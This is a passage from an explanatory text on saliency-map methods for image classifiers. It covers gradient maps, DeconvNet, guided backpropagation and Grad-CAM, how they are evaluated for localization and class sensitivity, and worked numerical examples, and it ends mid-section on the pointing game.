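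They used the test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, with 4952 photographs, and the validation set of COCO, with about 40,000 photographs and 80 classes. Photographs in both sets often contain several kinds of object. For comparison, they also tested always pointing at the centre of the photograph. They blurred the gradient and guided backpropagation maps slightly, because single bright pixels made the raw maps unreliable. The table gives their results for GoogLeNet alongside the ImageNet box errors.

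| Map | Hits, VOC | Hits, COCO | Box error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of photograph | 69.5% | 27.7% | – |
| Gradient | 79.3% | 42.6% | 41.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 74.3% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| CAM | 80.8% | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1% | 53.8% | 57.0% |

Zhang and colleagues' own method, excitation backprop, modifies backpropagation to send the signal back only through positive weights. The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not this class" from the map for the class. This version was by far the best at pointing to objects and nearly the worst at drawing boxes around them, because it highlights only the part that best separates the object from everything else. A map that does well on one of these tests can therefore fail the other.

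The gradient located objects about as accurately as CAM and much more accurately than always choosing the centre of the photograph. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient on both VOC and COCO. The gap widened on a harder subset of VOC, where the object was small and another class was also present. There the gradient scored 61.4%, guided backpropagation 49.4% and the centre 42.6%. The gradient also did better with two other networks, except with VGG-16 on COCO, where it scored 37.1% and guided backpropagation scored 38.6%. To do well on the harder photographs, a map must respond to the chosen class, which isn't necessary when a single object dominates the photograph.

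### The 2020 re-evaluation

By 2019, a series of papers had reported steady improvements on CAM. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, suspected that much of this progress came from better-tuned thresholds and settings. Researchers had been choosing these by checking results against hand-drawn boxes, sometimes on the test photographs, even though such boxes are supposed to be unavailable in weakly supervised localization.

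Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of annotated photographs, and scored the maps in ways that did not depend on one fixed threshold. Under these conditions, none of the later methods made a major improvement on CAM. The researchers also trained a simple network directly on the tuning photographs. Its average score over three collections was 72.3, compared with 64.5 for CAM. Training on a few annotated boxes per class therefore seems better than using them only for tuning.

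One test of gradient-based maps used 5000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection with object outlines for 100 classes. The score was average precision over pixels, which is high when pixels on the object are brighter than the rest. The gradient-based maps were heavily blurred before scoring. Averaged over three networks, the gradient scored 54.8, guided backpropagation 54.2 and class activation mapping (CAM) 60.5, while a fixed blob at the centre scored 46.7. The gradient beat guided backpropagation on all three networks, by at most one point.

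SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a photograph, did worse than the blob, at 44.4. Its maps, like DeSaliNet's, look cleaner than plain gradient maps, but neither method located objects better. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients of copies ranging from black to full brightness, raised the score to 57.5.

Choe and colleagues also gave a reason why image labels alone may not be enough to find an object. Suppose photographs labelled "duck" nearly always show water, and show more of it than of the duck's feet. A perfect model of the labels could then rate a patch of water as stronger evidence for "duck" than a patch showing feet:

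$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} < 1$$

Any threshold on the gradient map low enough to include the duck's feet would also include the water. Better training on the same photographs can't fix this, because the labels don't indicate which of the two is part of the duck. Adding photographs of lakes without ducks would help, since water would then be weaker evidence of a duck.

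### Localization in 2026

Tuning with hand-drawn boxes remains a problem. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that localization got significantly worse when they chose models and thresholds without these boxes. They recovered most of the loss with automatically generated boxes.

The scores have risen a long way since Choe and colleagues' study. In *TriLite*, Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) started with a transformer that had learned general visual features from 142 million unlabelled images. They kept it fixed and trained fewer than 800,000 added weights to sort the patches of a photograph into foreground, background and ambiguous. During training, the foreground patches had to be enough to predict the label, and the background patches had to be useless for predicting it.

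On ImageNet, TriLite had the correct class among its top five guesses and boxed the object correctly in 75.6% of photographs, compared with 54.9% for CAM on VGG-16. When the class was given, TriLite boxed the object correctly in 77.9% of photographs and CAM in 59.0%. TriLite's top-5 localization error of 24.4% is lower than the 29.9% of the supervised winner in 2013, although the two were measured on different sets of photographs.

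TriLite still made familiar errors, such as sometimes marking large parts of the surroundings for classes like basketball and skis. On a collection of bird photographs, its precision could also hurt its results. When a branch crossed a bird, the map correctly left out the branch, but this split the bird into pieces and made the boxes too small. Drawing one box around all the pieces improved the results by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

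TriLite produces its maps in a separate part of the model from the one that predicts the class, and the maps do not depend on the predicted class. They can show that a photograph has an object on the left, but not why the classifier labelled it a dog.

### Why a good score does not make a map faithful

A localization test compares a map with an outline that a person drew, so a map can pass without reflecting the network's reasons for its answer. The fixed blob, for example, scored 46.27 with GrabCut even though it doesn't depend on any network. After colour segmentation, even a map computed from the network may get credit for pixels that the network ignored.

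A map can correctly show what the network relied on and still miss the object, for example by marking the watermark on a photograph of a carton. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* describes a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" in which its method marked a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon did lower the class probability more than blurring the jar, probably because ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In the pointing game, a map that correctly showed this reliance on the spoon would count as a miss. Zhang and colleagues found similar cases among their own method's failures, where maps for "skis" pointed to the ski poles, which often appear with skis.

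If a network relies on the object, a faithful map should usually find it, so good localization is some evidence that a map is faithful. But using this evidence requires already knowing that the network relies on the object, which is often what the map was supposed to reveal. *MinhwaNet* (2026), on recognizing symbols in Korean folk paintings, therefore tests its maps by deletion and insertion. Deletion resembles the patch-replacement test of Samek and colleagues, while insertion adds the highest-ranked pixels to an empty image. Unlike comparison with a hand-drawn box, both tests credit a map for marking pixels that affect the network's output, even if they lie outside the object.

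## What does guided backpropagation change?

In most of the localization tests, guided backpropagation did no better than the plain gradient. It was designed to show which pattern in an image makes a particular unit in a network respond, not to locate objects. It builds on DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus published in November 2013, a month before Simonyan and colleagues' paper on gradient maps.

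### DeconvNet

A first-layer filter is easy to inspect because it is a tiny colour picture. A fourth-layer filter takes hundreds of activation maps as input, so a person learns very little from looking at its weights. Zeiler and Fergus therefore ran the network in reverse, from one activation back to the pixels. They called this a deconvnet, short for "deconvolutional network", a 2011 design that learned features without labels. The 2013 version reuses the classifier's filters and involves no further learning.

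A program first runs a photograph forward through the classifier and records the pooling switches. It picks one activation in the layer of interest and sets all the others in that layer to zero. Then it works down to the pixels, repeating three steps:

1. **Unpooling.** The program can't restore the values that max-pooling discarded. It puts the value it has at the position recorded by the switch and fills the rest of the window with zeros. In the earlier window with two 1s, a 5 and a 6, the value goes where the 6 was.
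2. **Rectification.** The program sets negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activation maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of one shouldn't be either.
3. **Filtering.** The program applies the transposed filters of the layer, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

The result resembles a small piece of the photograph, because the switches come from that photograph. For each activation map, Zeiler and Fergus showed reconstructions from the nine images that activated it most. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, some in the fourth to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The patches that activated one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to the grass in their backgrounds.

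The pictures also helped them improve Krizhevsky's design. Reconstructions from its second layer contained artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. Smaller filters and steps of two pixels removed the artefacts and improved classification.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their reconstructions with the grey square from their occlusion test. When the square covered the region shown in a reconstruction, activity in the corresponding activation map fell sharply. This is good evidence that DeconvNet finds the right region, but the square is too large to test whether each edge in the reconstruction matters.

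### Where DeconvNet departs from backpropagation

Simonyan and colleagues compared how DeconvNet and ordinary backpropagation handle each type of layer and found that the two methods differ only at the ReLU. At a max-pooling layer, DeconvNet's unpooling with switches is the same operation as backpropagation.

The flipped filters are also part of the gradient. Suppose a filter with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ slides along a row of pixels:

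$$y_i = a\,x_i + b\,x_{i+1} + c\,x_{i+2}$$

Pixel $x_5$ affects $y_3$ with weight $c$, $y_4$ with weight $b$ and $y_5$ with weight $a$. If $g_i$ is the backward signal arriving at $y_i$, the signal for $x_5$ is $c\,g_3 + b\,g_4 + a\,g_5$, so the backward pass applies the same filter in reverse order. A two-dimensional filter is flipped horizontally and vertically.

At a ReLU, backpropagation passes the signal back only if the unit was active in the forward pass, whereas DeconvNet passes it back only if the signal itself is positive. Mahendran and Vedaldi later noted that DeconvNet also differs from backpropagation by skipping, on the way back, the layers of Krizhevsky's network that rescale activations relative to their neighbours. Skipping these layers had little effect on the pictures.

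### The three ReLU rules

Guided backpropagation applies both criteria. Let $x$ be a ReLU's input on the forward pass and $g$ the backward signal arriving from the output side. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The signal that continues towards the pixels is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient:}\quad & g\cdot\mathbf{1}[x>0]\\
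\text{DeconvNet:}\quad & g\cdot\mathbf{1}[g>0]\\
\text{Guided backpropagation:}\quad & g\cdot\mathbf{1}[x>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[g>0]
\end{aligned}
$$

There are four possible cases:

| ReLU input | Arriving signal | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (active) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (active) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (inactive) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 (inactive) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

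Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only in the second row, where an active unit receives a negative signal. In the gradient, a negative signal means raising the unit's output would lower the score. Guided backpropagation removes the influence of such units.

In a network with several layers, this also removes some influences that raise the score. Suppose the score is $5 - u$, where $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(4 - v)$ and $v$ is 1. Then $u$ is 3 and the score is 2. Raising $v$ to 2 lowers $u$ to 2 and raises the score to 3, so the derivative with respect to $v$ is +1. But the signal arriving at $u$ is −1, so guided backpropagation stops it and $v$ gets a value of 0. The map can therefore omit the contribution of a unit that raises a class's score by suppressing evidence against that class.

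The finished map can still contain negative values because, after the last ReLU on the backward pass, the signal passes through the first layer's filters, and some of their weights are negative.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, three ReLUs and two class scores, A and B. The inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the three units have the values

$$
\begin{aligned}
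h_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3\\
h_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3\\
h_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The third unit is inactive because its input is −1. The class scores are

$$S_A = h_1 - h_2 + 2h_3 = 0, \qquad S_B = 2h_1 - h_2 + h_3 = 3$$

For score A, the signals arriving at the three ReLUs are 1, −1 and 2, the weights of the units in the score. Each signal that passes its ReLU is multiplied by that unit's input weights, which are (1, 1) for $h_1$, (2, −1) for $h_2$ and (−1, 1) for $h_3$. The results then add up to the map:

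- The gradient keeps the signals at the active units, $h_1$ and $h_2$. This gives 1·(1, 1) − 1·(2, −1) = (−1, 2).
- DeconvNet keeps the positive signals, at $h_1$ and $h_3$. This gives 1·(1, 1) + 2·(−1, 1) = (−1, 3).
- Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal at $h_1$, which is both active and positive. This gives (1, 1).

For score B, the signals are 2, −1 and 1. Each rule passes the same units as before, so the gradient is 2·(1, 1) − 1·(2, −1) = (0, 3), DeconvNet gives 2·(1, 1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (1, 3), and guided backpropagation gives 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2).

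The last two columns divide each map by its largest value, as a program might do for display.

| Rule | Map for A | Map for B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 2) | (0, 3) | (−0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| DeconvNet | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) | (−0.33, 1) | (0.33, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

After rescaling, the two guided maps are identical, although the scores depend on the inputs in different ways. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 lowers score A from 0 to −0.1 and leaves score B at 3. The gradient for $x_1$ is correct for both scores: −1 for A and 0 for B. Both guided maps have a positive value for $x_1$ and make it look as important as $x_2$.

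This example was contrived to produce identical maps, so it doesn't prove anything general. The weights of the three units have the same signs in both scores, so the guided rule lets only $h_1$ through each time, and the input weights of $h_1$ alone determine the map's pattern. A third score, $S_C = -h_1 + h_2$, would let only $h_2$ through and produce a different map, (2, −1). Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks behave like scores A and B.

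### Why a network without pooling needed a new rule

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation as a small part of *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper about which components of a convolutional network are necessary. They replaced each max-pooling layer with a convolutional layer whose filters move two positions at a time, which also shrinks the activation maps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best network without max-pooling had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.74% for its max-pooling counterpart. A larger version for ImageNet had a top-1 error of 41.2%, close to the 40.7% of Krizhevsky's network, and used about a sixth as many weights.

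They then tried to use DeconvNet to see what the ImageNet network had learned. That network has no max-pooling, so there are no switches, and DeconvNet's ReLU rule ignores the forward pass. The pictures so produced don't depend on any photograph, and they should show what a unit responds to in general. This worked for the first three layers, but in higher layers the method failed to produce sharp, recognizable structure.

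Springenberg and colleagues' explanation was that higher units respond to a wider range of patterns. A unit for dogs' faces, say, might respond to several breeds in several poses, so no single picture can represent what activates it. A reconstruction then has to use information from a particular photograph, which DeconvNet normally gets from the switches.

Ordinary backpropagation also gets information about the photograph from the ReLUs, since the photograph determines which of them are active. Springenberg and colleagues therefore kept backpropagation's condition and added DeconvNet's. They called the result "guided" because it adds a guidance signal from the higher layers. In their view, the pattern of active ReLUs partly replaces the missing switches.

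### The 2014 comparison

Springenberg and colleagues replaced the network's two-position steps with 2 by 2 max-pooling after training, so that they could compare the methods with switches available. They made pictures with backpropagation, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, starting from either the largest activation in the last convolutional layer or the largest class score. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, whereas DeconvNet failed completely without them.

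"Striving for Simplicity" acknowledges that DeconvNet may have been at a disadvantage because the network had been trained without pooling. As a control, the paper repeats the comparison on Caffenet, a publicly available network similar to Krizhevsky's and trained with max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures than DeconvNet.

All of this evidence was visual. The comparison for the last convolutional layer and the control showed four photographs each. Springenberg and colleagues didn't measure sharpness, compare the pictures with object outlines, or change the highlighted pixels to see whether the activation fell. They always started from the largest activation, so they had no maps of two different classes for the same photograph. Their stated aim was to show which part of an image most excites a given unit, so these omissions are less strange than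 they would be in a paper on locating objects or explaining classifications.

Mahendran and Vedaldi examined the ingredients separately by combining four ways of going back through a ReLU with two ways of going back through max-pooling, using a photograph of a trilobite. Removing negative backward signals was necessary to recover the edges in the photograph, and also requiring the unit to be active made the picture much sharper. Switches mattered less. Without them, with every value placed at the centre of its window, the guided rule still gave a picture that was arguably crisper than DeconvNet's with switches. This result comes from only one photograph, but it agrees with what Springenberg and colleagues had found.

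### An "imputed" gradient

Springenberg and colleagues noted in a figure caption that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version". Imputing a value means filling it in by some rule when the real value is missing or unsuitable. Later users often called guided backpropagation a gradient method without this qualification.

Unlike a guided map, a true gradient predicts how a score will respond to a slight change in a pixel, which anyone can check by making the change and running the network again. In the small network, the guided value of 1 for $x_1$ in score A has the wrong sign, and testing a smaller change in $x_1$ would not fix that. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly note that, in the family of methods they tested, only the true gradient has an immediate interpretation.

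Adding the guided maps of two scores also doesn't always give the guided map of their sum, as it would with gradients. In the small network, the sum of scores A and C is $2h_3$, which stays at zero for small changes to the input, so their gradients, (−1, 2) and (1, −2), cancel. Their guided maps, (1, 1) and (2, −1), add up to (3, 0), but the guided map of the combined score is (0, 0). Similarly, subtracting one class's guided map from another's doesn't generally give the guided map of the difference between their scores.

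### How the method spread

By 2016, guided backpropagation had a reputation for making the best pictures. Grün and colleagues included it in FeatureVis, a free software library, and judged that the method offered the "sharpest visualizations" of those they compared. They also applied it to four networks with top-1 errors from 41.8% to 23.4%, and thought that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused features. They showed this on two photographs, and the networks also differed in design, which may affect the sharpness of a picture regardless of what a network has learned.

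In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) applied guided backpropagation and an occlusion test to a model that answers questions about photographs. In an earlier study, people had sharpened the regions of a blurred photograph that helped them answer a question about it. For 1374 pairs of photographs and questions, Goyal and colleagues ranked the regions by their importance in each method's map and compared the ranking with people's choices. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.292 for guided backpropagation and 0.173 for the occlusion test. Between different people it was 0.623.

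The part of the model that processed the question contained no ReLUs, so the values for the words were true gradients, while those for the pixels were not. Goyal and colleagues interpreted both as showing where a small change would most affect the model's confidence, which is justified only for the words.

The method is still easy to use. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a library for explaining PyTorch models, lists guided backpropagation and DeconvNet among its standard methods. The two share almost all their code. At each ReLU, guided backpropagation computes the ordinary gradient and then sets negative values to zero, while DeconvNet sets negative values in the arriving signal to zero and ignores whether the unit was active.

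The altered rule applies only to ReLUs that the model's code defines as separate modules. According to Captum, it doesn't work properly for ReLUs that the code calls as plain functions. At those ReLUs, and at other kinds of unit such as the GELU found in many transformers, the signal follows the ordinary gradient rule. If a network has no ReLU modules, its "guided" map is the same as its gradient map.

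### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined guided backpropagation with a coarser map that depends more clearly on the class. Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM) to networks with fully connected layers, without changing or retraining them. It starts from the activation maps $A_k$ of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. For each map, the program averages the true gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions, and it uses these averages as weights:

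$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad L_c(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Big)$$

The coarse map $L_c$ is 14 by 14 for VGG-16, so it can show that the score for "tiger cat" depends on the region containing the cat, but not which details within that region matter. Guided backpropagation provides fine detail, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" (a dog breed) were nearly identical in a photograph of both animals.

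Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the coarse map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it by the guided map, pixel by pixel. Suppose a stripe on the cat and an edge of the dog's ear both have a guided value of 0.8, while the coarse map for "tiger cat" is 0.9 at the stripe and 0.1 at the ear. The products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the ear almost disappears. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried DeconvNet in place of guided backpropagation and got similar results, but with more artefacts and noise.

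The combined picture shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes in fine detail, but this doesn't show that the network recognized the cat by its stripes. The coarse map varies little from one pixel to the next, so almost all the detail comes from guided backpropagation. If that method marks a stripe merely because it is a strong edge, the stripe will still appear after the two maps are multiplied.

An occlusion test by Selvaraju and colleagues suggests that the fine detail from guided backpropagation adds little information about the network. On 2510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, they measured how well each map's ranking of regions agreed with how much the network's score changed when a patch covered each region. The average rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the two combined. Adding guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM's coarse map therefore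 raised the correlation by only 0.007, although covering patches is a crude way to test fine detail.

### Two medical studies from 2026

Researchers still use guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, especially in medicine. Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, trained a network on brain scans of 364 people with Parkinson's disease. The network learned to distinguish people with apathy, impulse control disorders, both or neither. The researchers made a guided map for each scan, looked for regions where the maps differed between groups, and then measured the brain tissue in those regions.

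They found no differences in anatomical measures such as volume and cortical thickness. Eight measures of image texture differed between the people with neither condition and the 23 with both, but the effects were small.

Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues warn that guided backpropagation can act mainly as an edge detector, so they also used integrated gradients, which highlighted similar but smaller areas. This agreement is reassuring, but the regions they then measured came from the guided maps. They had also put the scans through an edge-detection filter before training, which makes it harder to tell whether edges in a map reflect what the network relied on or just its input.

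The other study used Guided Grad-CAM on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads. In *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2026) trained networks to locate an extra electrical pathway in the heart. They used 8842 simulated ECGs from a computer model of one person's heart and divided the possible locations into 24 regions.

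Multiplying the two maps requires them to have the same size, and this limited which network Ragonesi and colleagues could explain. Their most accurate network classified 95.48% of the test ECGs correctly, but it merged the 12 leads in its first layer, so a Grad-CAM map couldn't distinguish them. They chose a network with an accuracy of 94.12% that treated each ECG as an image, with 200 time steps along one side and the 12 leads along the other. They added up the absolute values of the Guided Grad-CAM maps for each lead and found that lead V2 was the most important overall. They note that guided backpropagation doesn't focus on any class by itself, and they rely on the Grad-CAM factor to make the maps specific to one.

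## Does the map depend on which class is asked about?

Class sensitivity is how much a saliency map changes when it is computed for a different class score on the same photograph. Suppose a photograph shows a cat beside a dog, and someone presents a saliency map as the network's reason for the label "cat". The map for "dog" should then look different. If the two maps are the same, they may still show where the animals are, but they can't explain why the network preferred one label to the other.

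The scores of different classes have a lot in common. In AlexNet and VGG-16, every class score is a weighted sum of the same 4096 units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. If $h_k$ is the value of unit $k$ and $v_{ck}$ is its weight for class $c$, the gradient for a photograph $I$ is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} = \sum_k v_{ck}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial I}$$

The derivatives of the units are the same for every class, and only the weights $v_{ck}$ change from "cat" to "dog". The two backward passes therefore start with different signals but go through the same filters, active ReLUs and pooling switches. Only an experiment can show how different the finished maps look.

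### Swapping the neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored the pooling switches and the ReLU masks, which record the active units. They kept these fixed and changed only the starting point of the backward pass. For each method, they made one picture from the most active neuron in a layer, one from a randomly chosen neuron, and one from a random mixture of all the neurons with non-negative weights. They did this for the last pooling layer and the layer of class scores.

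The pictures barely changed, and they were most alike in the deeper layer. This was true of DeconvNet, DeSaliNet (Mahendran and Vedaldi's version of guided backpropagation) and the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the masks and switches largely determine the picture, and that the pictures describe individual neurons poorly. They judged the similarity by eye rather than measuring it.

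Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient and DeSaliNet emphasize whatever foreground object the network detected on the forward pass, whichever class score one starts from. DeconvNet, which uses the switches but not the masks, gave a nearly uniform response across the photograph, so they inferred that picking out the foreground requires the masks as well. Gradient maps may still have succeeded at locating objects because most of the photographs used for that task had one main object.

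The result also affects how to interpret Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions, which came from the nine images that activated each feature map most. If all nine show dogs' faces, a method that redraws the main object will produce nine dogs' faces, even if its output depends little on the chosen unit. The selection of images already reveals a good deal about the unit. Erhan and colleagues' technique avoids this problem because it starts from random pixels and computes new masks after every step.

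### How much the masks and switches reveal about the photograph

To find out how much information the masks and switches contain, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained inverse networks, which reconstruct a photograph from another network's output. They gave some of these networks the masks, some the switches and some both, and compared the reconstruction errors on photographs not used in training. With both, the error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone.

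The switches therefore seem to hold more of the detail needed to redraw a photograph, but they may not matter more to a saliency map. An inverse network learns to use whatever information it receives, whereas a backward pass follows a fixed rule. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that images made by guided backpropagation stayed fairly sharp without any switches.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the masks and switches to phase in a Fourier transform, which represents a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its crests fall). If one keeps a photograph's phases but randomizes the amplitudes, the edges are still recognizable. Similarly, masks and switches record where features occurred but not how strongly. When Mahendran and Vedaldi started DeSaliNet and DeconvNet from random positive values, the photograph's structure still appeared.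 The analogy illustrates this result but doesn't prove that the two effects have the same cause.

### Distances between the maps of two classes

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, reached a different conclusion about the gradient. They used a trained VGG-16 to make maps of a tabby cat for the highest-scoring class and for several classes chosen at random. The gradient map changed greatly from one class to another, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

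Nie and colleagues then measured how much the choice of class changes the map, using 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they picked two classes at random, made a map for each, and computed the $\ell_2$ distance between the maps (the square root of the sum of squared differences in their values). On average, this distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They took this as clear evidence that, of the three methods, only the gradient is class-sensitive.

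However, they found the same gap in a VGG-16 with random weights. That network has never learned what cats and dogs look like, so its gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" must differ for some other reason. A large distance shows that the map depends on the chosen score, but not that it marks the right object for each score. The small distances for guided backpropagation are easier to interpret, since two maps with nearly equal values everywhere can't mark different objects.

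A change in grain also increases the distance between two maps, just as a change in location does. For example, suppose a photograph is a row of eight pixels, with a cat in the left half and a dog in the right half. The table compares a map for "cat" with two possible maps for "dog". The last column shows each map after averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs, much as a viewer does when looking at a grainy picture from far away.

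| Map | Eight pixels | Averaged in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| "Dog", still marking the cat | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| "Dog", marking the dog | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

Both "dog" maps are at a distance of 2 from the "cat" map, although only one of them has moved to the dog. After averaging, the distance is 1 for the map that moved and 0 for the other. Gradient maps are grainy and guided backpropagation maps are smooth, so the raw distance may overstate how sensitive the gradient is to the class.

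*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) describes another case in which the distance between two classes' maps can be misleading. The maps came from deep Taylor decomposition, which divides a class score among the pixels. They were almost identical for some photographs, but for others one class had a negative score and its map was zero everywhere. This made the distance large even though the blank map located nothing. The paper also reports that guided backpropagation maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat" are very similar when compared by eye.

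### A panda that becomes a busby

Nie and colleagues also changed the network's answer by shifting the pixels of a panda photograph very slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error. The photograph still looked like a panda to people, but VGG-16 now labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the guided and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

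This is strong evidence against using guided backpropagation to explain the mistake, since its maps for "busby" and "panda" look alike. It is weaker evidence for the gradient, because the attack changed the pixels as well as the label. Smilkov and colleagues had added random noise, too faint for a person to see, to a photograph and found that the derivatives of one pixel fluctuated sharply as the noise increased, although the network classified every version correctly. Some of the change in the panda's gradient map could therefore have occurred with the label still "panda". Adding equally faint random noise to the panda would have shown how much, but Nie and colleagues report no such control.

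In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) altered ImageNet photographs with three kinds of attack, also on VGG-16. They judged that the maps from the existing methods they compared looked the same before and after an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the large change Nie and colleagues saw in the gradient. Both groups relied on looking at examples.

### Why the verdicts on the gradient differ

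Later papers disagree about what Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 experiment found. Nie and colleagues cite them among those who had observed that the gradient is very sensitive to the class. But Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that the class of the highlighted object "cannot be specified by manipulating class-specific neurons", and they included the gradient in this. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) and *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) cite the same experiment as evidence that the gradient is not class-sensitive. Vedaldi also co-wrote the 2020 paper. A year earlier, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) had said more cautiously that "some (but not all)" backpropagation methods give the same map for every output neuron.

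Much of the conflict probably comes from how each group compared the maps. Someone looking at two grainy maps notices that both are bright on the house, while the $\ell_2$ distance between them increases with every speck that has moved. An experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues suggests that the sign of the gradient also matters. For each of 1000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, they used VGG-16 to make a map for the highest-scoring class and another for the lowest-scoring class. They computed the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if they rank the pixels identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

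The correlation between the maps for the most likely and least likely classes was close to 1 at every layer tested with guided backpropagation. It was negative for a version of the gradient that adds up the three colour channels and keeps the sign, meaning that changes that raised the score of the most likely class tended to lower the score of the least likely one.

Taking absolute values can hide such a difference. Suppose three pixels have derivatives of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 for "corgi" and −0.7, 0.6 and −0.1 for the spider class "black widow". The signed values rank the pixels in opposite orders, giving a rank correlation of −1. The absolute values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for the corgi and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 for the spider, which rank the pixels in the same order and give a rank correlation of +1. Simonyan and colleagues' maps use absolute values, so they can look alike for two classes whose gradients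 are nearly opposite.

Rebuffi and colleagues consider a correlation of zero ideal because they think the map for a class absent from the photograph should be uninformative. That seems debatable for a gradient. If a photograph shows only a corgi, the pixels that would most affect the "black widow" score could well be on the corgi, because most of the detail is there. A map that marked the dog for both classes would then correctly show which pixels the scores are sensitive to. The tests with randomly chosen classes have the same weakness, since nobody knows what a correct map for an absent class looks like.

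### Photographs with two objects

When a photograph contains objects of both classes, the map for each class should point to that class's object. The difficult photographs in the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues contain more than one class, and the target object covers less than a quarter of the area. If a map ignores the class and the two objects are well apart, its brightest pixel can hit only one of them, so its accuracy over the two can't exceed 50%. In practice such a map can score higher, because the objects' boxes can overlap and a photograph may count for only one of its classes.

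Rebuffi and colleagues later repeated the game with other versions of the networks. The table gives both studies' hit rates, in percent, on the difficult PASCAL VOC photographs. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet, and ResNet-50 is a deeper network from 2015.

| Study and network | Centre of photograph | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CNN-S | 42.6 | 59.8 | 45.9 |
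| Zhang and colleagues, VGG-16 | 42.6 | 56.8 | 52.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GoogLeNet | 42.6 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, VGG-16 | 42.4 | 66.4 | 53.0 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 42.4 | 70.3 | 67.9 |

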